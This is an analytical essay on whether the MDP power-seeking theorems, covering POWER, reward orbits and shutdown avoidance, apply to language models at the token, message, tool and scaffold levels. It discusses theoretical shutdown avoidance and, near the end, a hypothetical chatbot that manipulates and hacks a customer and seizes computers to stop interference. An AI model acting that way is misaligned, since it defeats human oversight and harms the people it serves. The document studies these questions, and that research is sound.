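# Whether Markov decision process power-seeking results are well-defined for language model policies

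## What the power-seeking theorems say and what they need

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what an agent would do if it acted perfectly on a goal that nobody has specified yet. They concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns from reward. In many of these processes, keeping options open is best for most possible goals, and avoiding shutdown is one way to do so. Before these results were proved, Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued informally that agents with very different goals would converge on the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

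Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and his colleagues proved the theorems. Their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019), presents what they describe as the first formal theory of how optimal policies tend to behave. It appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021.

People now want to apply these theorems mostly to language models, which read and write text as sequences of tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a large body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples or with rewards, so that it answers questions or finishes tasks the way they want. To make it an agent, they add a scaffold, a program that runs the model's tool calls, manages what text it sees and decides when to call it again. The theorems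 assume a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for getting from one state to the next. A language model doesn't come with these already defined, so one has to define them before asking whether the theorems are true of it.

### States, policies and visits

A rewardless Markov decision process (MDP) has three parts: a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Adding a reward function R, which in these theorems assigns one number to each state, makes this a full MDP. A policy assigns an action to each state.

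Future reward is usually discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. An agent with γ near 0 cares mostly about the next state, while one with γ near 1 gives later rewards almost as much weight as earlier ones. As γ approaches 1, the total can grow without limit, so average reward per step is used instead. Rewards the agent receives only on the way to the states where it stays or cycles don't affect that average.

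The proofs rest on a bookkeeping device. Follow a policy from state s and add up, for every state, the discounted number of visits. This gives a list of numbers with one entry per state, the visit distribution:

f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ · (probability of being in each state at step t)

The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the state's entry in the policy's visit distribution times its reward. F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from s. Each option is therefore a vector in F(s), a goal is a vector of state rewards, and acting optimally means choosing the option with the largest dot product with the goal.

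For average reward, the corresponding object is the recurrent state distribution, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. RSD(s) is the set of these distributions available from state s. The simplest ones come from states where the agent can stay. A state is a one-state cycle if some action keeps the agent there, and terminal if every action does. These models usually represent shutdown as a terminal state.

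### POWER

Turner and colleagues wanted a measure of how much an agent can still achieve from a given state, whatever its goal turns out to be. Take a distribution over reward functions, work out the best obtainable value from s under each, and average. Two repairs are necessary. The agent has no control over the state it is already in, so that state's own reward comes off. And total value diverges as γ nears 1, so the measure needs rescaling:

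POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the value of the best policy for R, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions.

The running example is a small world with a shutdown state and two rooms, where each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has POWER 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent can never leave it. In one state of the right-hand room, the agent can either stay put or move to a neighboring state and stay there, so that state's POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The left-hand room also has a neighboring state, but the agent can occupy it only every other step. POWER in that room is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

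These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its probability on the function that assigns 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, the shutdown state has the maximum possible POWER. An action that leads to more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which three end states are reachable, and another leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which only two of those three are reachable. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the higher-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions.

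### Orbits and "most"

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution over reward functions by counting the reward functions in each orbit. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. In the theorems, "most reward functions favour an option" means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour the option as oppose it.

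In a simple three-state example, a machine can be off, in room x or in room y, and it starts in x. From either room it can stay, move to the other room or switch itself off, and once off, it stays off. The rewards 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the states in six ways, with one reward per state. Since the machine can reach any of the three states and remain there, it does best by settling in whichever state has reward 2.

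| Reward of off, x, y | Best place to settle | Same rewards with off and y swapped | Best place then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | off | 0, 1, 2 | y |
| 2, 0, 1 | off | 1, 0, 2 | y |
| 1, 2, 0 | x | 0, 2, 1 | x |
| 0, 2, 1 | x | 1, 2, 0 | x |
| 1, 0, 2 | y | 2, 0, 1 | off |
| 0, 1, 2 | y | 2, 1, 0 | off |

Two members of the orbit favour off and four favour staying on. Any three different rewards give the same split. If the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the orbit has only three members, one favouring off and two favouring staying on. If all three rewards are equal, the orbit has a single member, which favours neither because all choices are equally good. This case still satisfies the definition, which requires only that at least as many members favour staying on as favour off.

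In symbols, let f and g be two quantities that depend on the reward function. Then f ≥most g means that for every R,

#{R′ in the orbit of R : f(R′) > g(R′)} ≥ #{R′ in the orbit of R : f(R′) < g(R′)}.

The paper states this for distributions over reward functions, with a single known R as a special case.

This is a count and does not by itself give a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they weight every member of an orbit equally, although some may be more likely than others to occur in practice. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection much more forcefully in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible version of him, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have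 turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says that since most agent goals conflict with human ones, an agent "would very probably resist correction". The "probably" needs an extra premise about which goals an agent is likely to end up with. The 2021 paper supplies one only for someone with no information at all, who should expect an arbitrary reward function to behave like most of its orbit. It adds that people do have information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. How much weight to give a count of goals depends on what we know about how a system got its goal, and we know quite a lot about that for a trained system.

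### Three results

All three results require an environment symmetry, which is a relabelling φ of states under which the futures available after one action contain a copy of the futures available after another. The relabelling must swap states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at one state s. Let F(s | a) be the visit distributions available from s when the policy takes a there. Suppose φ turns every member of F(s | a′) into a member of F(s | a), that is, φ·F(s | a′) ⊆ F(s | a). If a′ can never lead back to s, then for most reward distributions with bounded support the agent has at least as much expected POWER after a as after a′, at every discount rate. And if the agent at s can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an action with identical effects), then, again at every discount rate,

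P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ),

where P(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is optimal at s when R comes from the chosen distribution. For a single known R it is 1 or 0. The paper's household illustration is a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase straight away strictly shrinks the set of available futures, so optimal policies tend not to.

Theorem 6.13 is about average reward, and about where the agent ends up as opposed to what it does next. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run distributions from RSD(s), where D contains a copy of D′. Suppose also that the states visited in D or D′ play no part in any other long-run option that is strictly best for some reward function. Then

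P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average).

Corollary 6.14 is the special case that yields the shutdown result. Write e(x) for staying in state x for good. If the agent can be sure of reaching and keeping x, and can equally be sure of reaching and keeping some other state, then

P(RSD(s) without e(x), average) ≥most P({e(x)}, average).

So in each orbit, ending up somewhere other than x is optimal at least as often as ending up in x. If a third such state exists, the reverse inequality does not hold.

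### The swap argument

One argument lies behind all of these. Suppose a reward function R makes a′ strictly better than a. Let φR be the same reward function after the swap, and write best(a, R) for the highest value open to the agent after taking a. Then

best(a′, φR) ≤ best(a, R) < best(a′, R) ≤ best(a, φR).

The middle inequality is the assumption. The outer two hold because every future after a′ has a counterpart after a that earns the same under φR as the original earns under R, and this remains true with R and φR exchanged. So whenever R favours a′, its partner φR favours a. Different reward functions have different partners, so an orbit cannot contain more members that favour a′ than members that favour a. In the table above, swapping off and y exchanges the two "off" rows with the two "y" rows, and the two "x" rows with each other.

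When the agent has actions besides a and a′, a can beat a′ without being the best action. The side conditions in Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 handle this by ensuring that there is a swap that leaves the remaining options unchanged, so a is compared with the same alternatives before and after. The problem doesn't arise in Corollary 6.14, because x and "everywhere else" already cover every long-run option.

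### Shutdown in Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues apply Corollary 6.14 to Pac-Man. They keep the game's movement rules but ignore its score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration. In the position they show, going left leads to immediate death, while thousands of long-run distributions remain reachable in the other directions. The corollary implies that, for most reward functions, average-optimal policies do not end in the game-over state on the left.

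The corollary only rules out staying in a given state. A robot that tends not to idle in the middle of a room may still pass through it. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so an agent that doesn't end there must never enter. For most reward functions, the agent therefore doesn't go left.

In the 2021 results, "most" means at least half of each orbit. The follow-up by Turner and his supervisor Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises this minimum to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in the two-room world, where shutdown is one of four states in which the agent could stay for good. For Pac-Man, the same paper suggests that perhaps one state-based reward function in a million makes it average-optimal to die immediately.

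The detail about the final configuration matters because the corollary needs another state in which the game can stand still. The ghosts keep moving while the player lives, so most of the other one-state cycles are presumably game-over screens that the player reaches by dying later and elsewhere. If all the screens are merged into one state, the corollary may have no other state to swap it with, and survival need not be optimal for most reward assignments. For example, suppose an agent can either stay in an off state or alternate forever between two other states, and the rewards 1, 1 and 0 are assigned to the three states. The loop is better if off gets the 0. In the other two arrangements, off gives 1 per step and the loop averages 1/2, so off is better in two of the three cases.

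The restriction to average reward also matters. Thorstad restates the results for discounted reward and concludes that, in the two-room world, going left is better than shutdown under most reward functions at every discount rate. The options result doesn't cover this case. Shutdown puts the agent in its final state after one step, while going left first takes it through an entrance where it cannot stay, so no relabelling makes one a copy of the other. The conclusion is also false. Suppose one of the eight states has reward −1 and the others have 0. Going left is better under one reward function in this orbit, the one that penalises shutdown. Shutdown is better under two, the one that penalises the entrance and the one that penalises the only state in the left room where the agent can settle. The other five are ties. This does not affect the published shutdown theorem, which concerns average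 reward. Turner and colleagues leave the link between average reward and discount rates just below 1 to future work.

### What someone has to supply

Before any of these results yields a conclusion about a system, somebody has to provide the following.

- A finite set of states, including a decision about what counts as the same state twice.
- A set of actions.
- Transition rules that stay fixed while the reward function varies.
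- A reward domain, meaning the things a reward function can tell apart. The theorems let every state carry its own number and treat every reshuffling as another reward function on the same footing.
- A symmetry φ that meets the copy condition and the side conditions. Corollary 6.14 is undemanding here, since any two states the agent can surely reach and keep will do.
- A rule that links reward to behaviour. In the 2021 paper the agent follows an optimal policy, either at a stated discount rate or for average reward.

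The rules of Pac-Man settle most of the first three items and the mathematician is free to choose the rest, but for a language model none of the items is settled.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their theorems. The results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, and they grant that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up relaxes the optimality requirement. An agent in an MDP sees the full state, but most real tasks are only partially observable. The theorems also require exact similarity between sets of futures, which irregular randomness in an environment can break. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets to later work, and they call the symmetries behind Proposition 6.9 hard to satisfy. They conjecture that optimal policies would gather resources at the expense of other agents, and they state that their results do not mathematically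 prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

Some of these gaps concern whether the theorems are true of a system, and others concern whether they have a definite meaning for it at all. Asking whether the results are "well-defined" can mean asking any of three questions. The first is whether some MDP has states, actions and transitions that reproduce what the system does. The second is whether facts about the system single out one such MDP, or whether two careful people could write down different ones that are equally justified. The third is whether the theorem is informative in the chosen MDP, which it is not if it holds only because the counts are tied or fails to apply because the symmetry is missing.

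Pac-Man shows how the answers can differ. An MDP certainly fits the game, because if the state records the maze, the player, the ghosts and the remaining dots, the next position follows from the rules. It is less clear whether two game-over screens are one state or two, since the game plays the same either way and how to count states is disputed. The theorem's result depends on the count. With thousands of separate game-over screens, nearly every reward function favours staying alive for now, but with only one, the corollary may not apply.

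## Is the decision process a fact about the system or a modelling choice?

A general objection to the power-seeking theorems is that their conclusions depend on how somebody chose to describe a system. The dispute over game-over screens is a small case of this objection, which has three premises.

1. The theorems compare options by counting reward functions, and they get those reward functions by reshuffling rewards among states.
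2. An option that leads to more separate states where the agent can stay will therefore tend to win under more of the reshufflings.
3. Nothing about the system settles whether two similar outcomes are one state or two.

If all three are true, a modeller can reverse a result just by redescribing the system.

The three-state machine from the previous section shows how easily this happens. It starts in room x and can settle in x, in room y or in off. If we replace off with k permanent off states, each one step away, a machine that maximises average reward should still settle in the state with the highest reward. When all the rewards differ, that is an off state in k/(k + 2) of the reshufflings. This share is a third with one off state, as in the earlier table, half with two and 60% with three. With a million off states, switching off is best in all but about two reshufflings per million.

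Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, so the argument is about premise 3.

### Turner's reply

Turner once accepted this objection. He explains why he changed his mind in a 2021 blog post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, whose title largely summarises his argument.

A trained policy is a function that runs on a computer, and its builder chooses how to encode its inputs and outputs. The input might be a game screen or a camera image, and the output might be a number sent to a motor or to the program running the game. These two encodings make up the interface. Once the interface exists, nobody chooses which input follows an output. In a game, pressing a given button at a given screen leads to a particular next screen with some probability, and anyone can find out these transition rules. If the next input depends only on the current input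 and the latest action, then the inputs are the states of an MDP and the outputs are its actions.

The post's example is the claim that being caught by Pac-Man's red ghost is secretly 5 googolplex different game-over states. (A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.) Turner treats this as a claim about the input encoding and calls it "falsifiable and false". The arithmetic supports this, since an input with that many possible values would need more than 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He also accepts that if there were that many distinguishable game-over states, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

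Turner adds that anyone who makes this claim is also claiming that a reward function could, in theory, tell all these states apart. Splitting the off state into a million copies doesn't change how the machine moves, but it introduces new goals, such as preferring off state 7 to off state 8. If all the copies must share one reward, the count is the same as before the split, and off is optimal in a third of cases.

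This determines how many game-over states Pac-Man has, which the previous section left open. There are thousands if the game shows the final position after the player dies, and only one if it shows the same blank screen every time. It is strange for a conclusion about survival to depend on this number, because a programmer could change it by editing the display without changing the ghosts.

### Who chooses the interface

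In the comments, a reader called Adam agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his reasons. He wrote that once somebody has picked an interface, the world determines the rest, so the subjectivity enters with the interface. He proposed a Pac-Man with only three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Each direction from the start leads to one of the other two states, which are permanent. Swapping the rewards of those two states turns every goal that favours living into one that favours dying, so equal numbers of goals favour each.

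Turner answered that the interface depends on the architecture people actually use, which is an empirical question. Adam replied that choosing the architecture is the subjective decision. They seem to mean different things by a choice. An engineer chooses the length of a bridge, but anyone can measure it once it is built. Likewise, a developer who trains a player on full game screens has ruled out the three-state version, and a player that received only those three inputs couldn't steer around a maze. Adam similarly noted that the need for good performance favours more states while the wish for a simple model favours fewer, and he expected models near a workable compromise to lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

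Turner doesn't claim that each task has only one right interface. To predict what optimal policies would do in the systems people build, he would

- take the underlying environment,
- consider the encodings that developers might supply,
- fix a distribution over the goals they would be likely to assign under each encoding, and
- see what the theory predicts.

Turner says this recipe leaves no subjective degrees of freedom. That is true only once the forecaster's beliefs are fixed, because two people with different beliefs about architectures or goals will get different predictions from it. Turner also finds it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little practical difference to the prediction, but he doesn't claim this yet. Applying the theorems to a messy system would require that claim or something like it.

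### Dreamland

The interface reply applies to states that exist only in the formal description. Thorstad considers a case where somebody actually builds the extra states. He takes the world with a shutdown state and two rooms and replaces shutdown with a closed network called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland over either room, at every discount rate.

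Proposition 6.9 applies to the comparison between Dreamland and the left-hand room because Dreamland has a state to match the room's entrance, which shutdown lacked. If the agent can also stay put in each Dreamland state, three states are enough, since each room consists of an entrance and two other states. Adding more makes the result more lopsided. If Dreamland has 93 of the world's 100 states and all the rewards differ, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 93% of the reshufflings. In those cases, an agent that maximises average reward should go there and stay. Dreamland may also be the best choice in some of the other reshufflings.

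Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger wouldn't last, because developers could remove it by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognise the trick and value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that response. But if a large network is worth no more to the agent than a single state, then we can no longer infer much about whether agents will avoid shutdown from its being a single state. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, adds that we would then have to discuss how agents actually evaluate states, and that most of the results would be of no use for that.

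A defender can accept the prediction about Dreamland, because the theorems are conditional on an environment and Dreamland is a different environment. Turner had already made the same point about 5 googolplex ways to die. But this doesn't show that Dreamland would make anyone safer. It attracts agents whose goals distinguish between ways of counting sheep as readily as between any other outcomes. Developers mostly try to give agents goals about the outside world, such as a working program or a satisfied customer, and an agent with a goal like that gains nothing from Dreamland, however large it is. The network also has to run on a computer that somebody could switch off, so even an agent that cared which sheep it counted would have a reason to keep the computer on.

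This answer relies on what agents value, which is exactly what Thorstad says the discussion would come down to. But a defender who gives it can still count reshufflings, over a smaller set of goals. Suppose every Dreamland state must have the same reward. Dreamland then counts as a single place to settle, alongside one state in the left-hand room and two in the right-hand room. At least three-quarters of the reshufflings now favour staying out, the figure Turner and Tadepalli give for avoiding shutdown. So in the same 100-state world, at least 93% of reshufflings favour entering Dreamland if reward functions can give its states different rewards, and at least 75% favour staying out if they can't. In the 2021 thread, Turner argued similarly about a process enlarged with a log of every action, saying that goals carried over from the smaller process keep their old tendencies.

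The defender still has to explain why the sheep-counting states should share a reward when the states in the rooms don't. If an agent were also indifferent between all the ways of staying awake, there would be one reward for being awake and one for being asleep, and the counts would tie. Neither the transition rules nor the interface settles this. The interface determines what an agent could distinguish, but not which differences its goals are likely to depend on. Thorstad's dilemma shows that the reward domain has to be justified separately, though it doesn't refute the theorems.

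### Where the agent ends

Turner's reply also assumes that a finished system has one interface, which is doubtful even for a simple game player. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that learns Atari games from the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the picture before passing it to the neural network. We can treat the shrinking as part of the game, so the agent receives small pictures, or as part of the agent, so it receives large ones. The program runs identically either way, but two game-over screens that differ only in fine detail are separate states with large pictures and may be a single state with small ones.

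The expected return of a fixed policy doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment, because we can run the policy and average the results without saying where the agent ends. According to Jiang, the optimal policy and the optimal values do depend on the boundary. This is a problem for the theorems, which are about optimal policies, and for POWER, which is an average of optimal values.

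In Jiang's smallest example, a mathematical guarantee changes while the system stays the same. There are two equally common situations, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. If a learner can't tell them apart, we can also describe them as one situation that gives a reward of 1 half the time. The learner's average reward is 0.5 under either description, because only one action is available. But a standard analysis guarantees an average of 0.5 if we describe one situation, and only −0.5 if we describe two.

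An MDP's state also has to be Markov, and raw inputs often aren't. For example, a single camera image doesn't show how fast a ball is moving. Jiang mentions the usual fix, which is to treat the whole history of inputs and actions as the state. But then two different histories never lead to the same state, which changes the counts again.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, turn the point about boundaries into a general claim about agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue that we can attribute agency only relative to a reference frame made up of four commitments:

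- where the boundary between the system and its surroundings lies,
- which variables we use to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions,
- what counts as really pursuing a goal, and
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20°, so we need some further principle to dismiss that goal as trivial. The boundary between a system and its surroundings can also depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

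The paper does support relativity to a chosen boundary. Its first claim, which draws on Jiang, is that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries and that key quantities can change with the choice. However, the paper describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a formal proof to later work. It also calls the choice of frame arbitrary, which its examples don't establish, since several boundaries can be possible without being equally good for a given purpose. It leaves open how to choose between frames and suggests predictive or explanatory power as one possible standard. A quantity can be relative to a frame and still be well-defined. For example, a train passenger's speed may be exactly zero relative to the seat and exactly 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track.

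Shutdown is harder to fit into this picture. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from the environment it acts on. Turner's reply relies on that separation, and he sets hardware failures aside as not worth modelling over the timescales of training. But switching off an AI system is a hardware event. When the character in Pac-Man dies, the program playing the game keeps running and can still receive the game-over screen. If someone switches off that program, it receives no further input, so if states are inputs, being off isn't a state. The modeller has to add an off state by hand and decide whether to use just one or a separate one for every situation in which someone could switch the program off. The interface was supposed to make that decision unnecessary. Ofer, another commenter in the 2021 thread, asked what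 the transition function would look like while the agent's computer is down. Turner agreed that this complicates things but was confident that POWER would adapt to an appropriate model.

### Four interfaces in one language model

A language model agent has several interfaces, one inside another. Each has inputs and outputs that anyone with access to the system can check.

| Interface | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as the environment |
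|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the text so far | the next token | whatever adds the token and supplies new text |
| Message | the conversation so far | a whole reply | the user and the chat software |
| Tool call | the task and the results of earlier calls | a call with its arguments, or a final answer | the tools and whatever they act on |
| Scaffold | a request from a person or another program | everything the program does in response | the world outside the program |

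Turner's argument works at each of these levels. For example, the claim that an agent can send email is a claim about code. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs, gives an example of two agents that share a stored memory. A research agent can search the web and hand work over to an operations agent, which can send email but needs approval every time. All of this is written in the program, and a reader can check it as easily as the buttons in Pac-Man. But the program doesn't determine which agent a theorem should be about. The research agent has no email tool, but the two agents together can write an email and submit it for approval. We also have to choose whether to treat the person who approves it as part of the environment.

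Turner writes about the policy function that developers train, which for a language model is the network. Read literally, his argument therefore applies at the token interface. Even there, the boundary between agent and environment isn't obvious. The network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate code, the sampler, draws one. If the sampler is part of the agent, an action is a token. If it is part of the environment, an action is a whole list of probabilities, and there are vastly more possible lists than tokens. There is a similar question about states. A model can often spell the same word with different sequences of tokens, so two token-level states can be the same text, and these duplicates actually exist, unlike the 5 googolplex game-over states.

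Turner's recipe handles several possible interfaces by treating them as alternatives that developers might build. With a language model agent, all four interfaces are present at once, so even someone who knows the architecture completely still has to choose among four decision processes. The choice matters because the processes differ even in what is permanent. The end-of-sequence token, with which a model ends its response, is final if the process is a single response. In a conversation it only ends a turn, and under a scaffold that calls the model again it is a routine step. So anyone who says that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown has to say which interface they mean and what counts as shutdown there.

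## Tokens as actions and text as the state

Researchers who train large language models (LLMs) with reinforcement learning already define a decision process at the token level, so applying the power-seeking theorems doesn't require a new one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found that most of it uses the same setup. The theorems apply to this setup, but they imply very little about what a model would write.

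### The standard definition

Let V be the vocabulary, meaning all the tokens a model can produce, and let the context window be the longest text it can take in at once. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, define the process like this:

- A state is a sequence of tokens that fits in the context window, with blanks where there is no token yet.
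- An action is any token in V.
- The transition rule appends the token to the text, so T(s, a) = [s, a] with probability 1.
- A state that contains the end-of-sequence token is absorbing, which is another word for terminal. Whatever the model does next, T(s, a) = s.

In the paper's example, the first state is "The color of the sky" followed by two blanks. The model fills the first blank with "is" and the second with "blue", which leaves no more steps. This definition treats the sampler as part of the policy, so once the policy picks a token, the next state is certain.

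The definition contains no reward function. Sun and van der Schaar stress that developers have to build one from data, because text generation has no equivalent of winning a game. The missing reward function is not a problem for the theorems, which also start from an MDP without one. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a reward only at the final step, when the model produces the end-of-sequence token or reaches the maximum length, and 0 at every earlier step.

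According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training software sets the discount rate to 1. Sun and van der Schaar explain that a correct response of 300,000 tokens is then worth as much as one of 300 tokens.

In the theorems, an agent that settles in a permanent state collects that state's reward at every step, whereas a trainer rewards a finished response once. If only finished responses earn reward, responses rank in the same order under both methods, because average reward doesn't depend on what happens before the agent settles. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, which concern average reward, are therefore the ones that fit how people usually train language models.

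Not every formulation treats finished responses as states. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) includes only unfinished texts. It sets the discount rate to 0 when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, so the next state is a dummy whose value never matters. This makes no difference to training, but it removes the permanent states that the average-reward theorems compare. Applying those theorems requires adding the finished responses back as states, which is easy to justify here because each response already has its own reward.

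### Every text has one history

In this process the model never deletes a token, so each state contains a complete log of the actions that led to it, and different sequences of actions after the same prompt always produce different states. The states therefore form a tree that starts at the prompt and branches at every token, and its branches never rejoin. When a process has a deadline, the best action usually depends on how much time is left. Clavier and colleagues point out that here, conveniently, the length of the state already shows this.

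The tree of possible texts is finite, as the theorems require, but enormous. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens.

Some systems don't keep the full text. Yang and colleagues describe one method that periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary, and another, PENCIL, that erases intermediate reasoning that is no longer needed. Developers also often cut off the oldest part of a long text. In all of these systems, two different histories can lead to the same state, so the graph is no longer a tree. Most training work does keep the full text, though, and a toy version of that process is small enough to count by hand.

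### Eight strings of the same length

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, a and b, and the model must write exactly three tokens. There are 8 complete strings, and each is a permanent state. Whichever token the model writes first, it can still reach four of these strings. For example, after a it can finish with aaa, aab, aba or abb.

Proposition 6.9 applies to this choice. The relabelling φ changes the first letter of every text, so it swaps a with b, ab with bb, aab with bab, and so on. This maps everything the model could do after a onto everything it could do after b. The side conditions hold because no text leads back to the prompt and the model can reach these texts only through their own first letters. The same relabelling also maps everything after b onto everything after a, so the proposition holds with a and b exchanged. Every orbit therefore contains exactly as many reward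 functions that favour a as favour b, at every discount rate.

POWER gives the same answer. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then under average reward the POWER of a state with n complete strings still available is the expected maximum of n draws, which is n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 8/9 before the model writes anything, 4/5 after one token, 2/3 after two and 1/2 after three. Every token reduces the number of available strings, but a and b reduce it equally, so choosing one is no more POWER-seeking than choosing the other.

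With fixed-length responses, a token that begins a refusal leaves as many complete strings available as a token that begins a threat. A larger vocabulary or a higher length limit doesn't change this.

The tie depends on the model being free to write anything. Yang and colleagues describe systems that block any token that would break a required format. If a format allowed only aaa after an initial a but left b unrestricted, four of the five remaining strings would start with b, and so would the best string in 80% of reshufflings. That result would come from the format, and restricting b in the same way instead of a would reverse it.

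### Adding an end token

Real models can stop early. Suppose the model can now write between zero and three letters, and after three it can only stop. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible responses, including the empty one. The first choice now has three options:

| First action | Responses still available | Probability that it is optimal | POWER afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1/15 | 1/2 |
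| a | 7 | 7/15 | 7/8 |
| b | 7 | 7/15 | 7/8 |

These figures again use independent uniform rewards and average reward. Corollary 6.14 applies because the empty response is one permanent state and the model can reach fourteen others with certainty, so stopping at once isn't optimal for most reward functions. The same is true after one or two letters, when stopping is optimal with probability 1/7 and 1/3, respectively.

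The theorem does apply to a language model's decision process here, but it only favours continuing over stopping at this step, not a over b. The model also can't keep its options open indefinitely, because every step either ends the response or uses up some of the remaining length.

The conclusion becomes more extreme and less useful as the vocabulary grows. In the toy case, the best response has the maximum length of three letters with probability 8/15. With 128,000 tokens, more than 99.999% of possible responses have the maximum length, whatever that maximum is, so by the same calculation, the best response is almost always that long. Nearly all of those responses are gibberish. Real models do sometimes write longer responses as training goes on, but for other reasons.

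In a conversation, the end-of-sequence token only ends a turn, so this is not avoiding shutdown in the ordinary sense.

Even the conclusion "do not stop yet" depends on the discount rate. Stopping, like shutdown in the two-room world, leads to a permanent state in one step, and writing a letter doesn't, so Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover the choice between them. If every state has its own independent reward and the discount rate is close to 0, only the next state matters, and stopping at once is optimal with probability 1/3.

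Discounting has a much larger effect if only finished responses earn rewards. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is 0.5, stopping immediately is best in about 65% of draws, because discounting cuts the reward for a three-letter response to an eighth. Yang and colleagues note that a rate below 1 favours shorter outputs and that researchers have rarely tried one with language models.

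### The sales chatbot

Turner and Ofer argued about text as a state several years before these training papers, in the 2021 comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Ofer described a salesperson chatbot for which an episode is one exchange with a customer and the state is everything the two have written. He asked whether the state would include messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, nothing ever takes away the chatbot's options, and he argued that POWER is then the same in every state.

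In the eight-string tree, POWER is the same only for texts of the same length. It could be the same everywhere only if the tree never ended, and the theorems cover only finite processes. Differences in POWER between lengths are not evidence of power-seeking, because the actions available at any given text still tie.

Turner agreed with Ofer about POWER and didn't think it was a problem. He saw no goals in this setting that most reward functions would share. Ofer replied that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that no agent is more capable than an optimal policy, and that optimal policies in a text-only process have no such tendencies. He thought Ofer was switching between the text-only process and one that contains customers, computers and money, where the chatbot might gain resources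 or lose the ability to act. If the company could shut the chatbot down for writing strange messages, for example, some texts would lead to fewer options than others, breaking the tie between them.

Ofer then proposed a state that records the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet. To avoid the question of what happens when the chatbot's computer is off, he let its messages appear in the world by magic. He suggested that the usual reasons to seek power would apply in a world that complicated.

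Turner argued that nothing on this planet can expand or restrict what the chatbot can write. Each sequence of messages is still one path through a regular tree, even with a description of the world attached to each point. If most goals favoured taking over the planet, most goals would also favour the corresponding strings in the text-only process, which he considered absurd.

Ofer was considering a particular goal, maximising the customer's payments. If some message would let the chatbot hack the customer and take over most of the world's computers, sending it could well be optimal for that goal. Turner didn't deny this, but argued that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, which one example doesn't establish.

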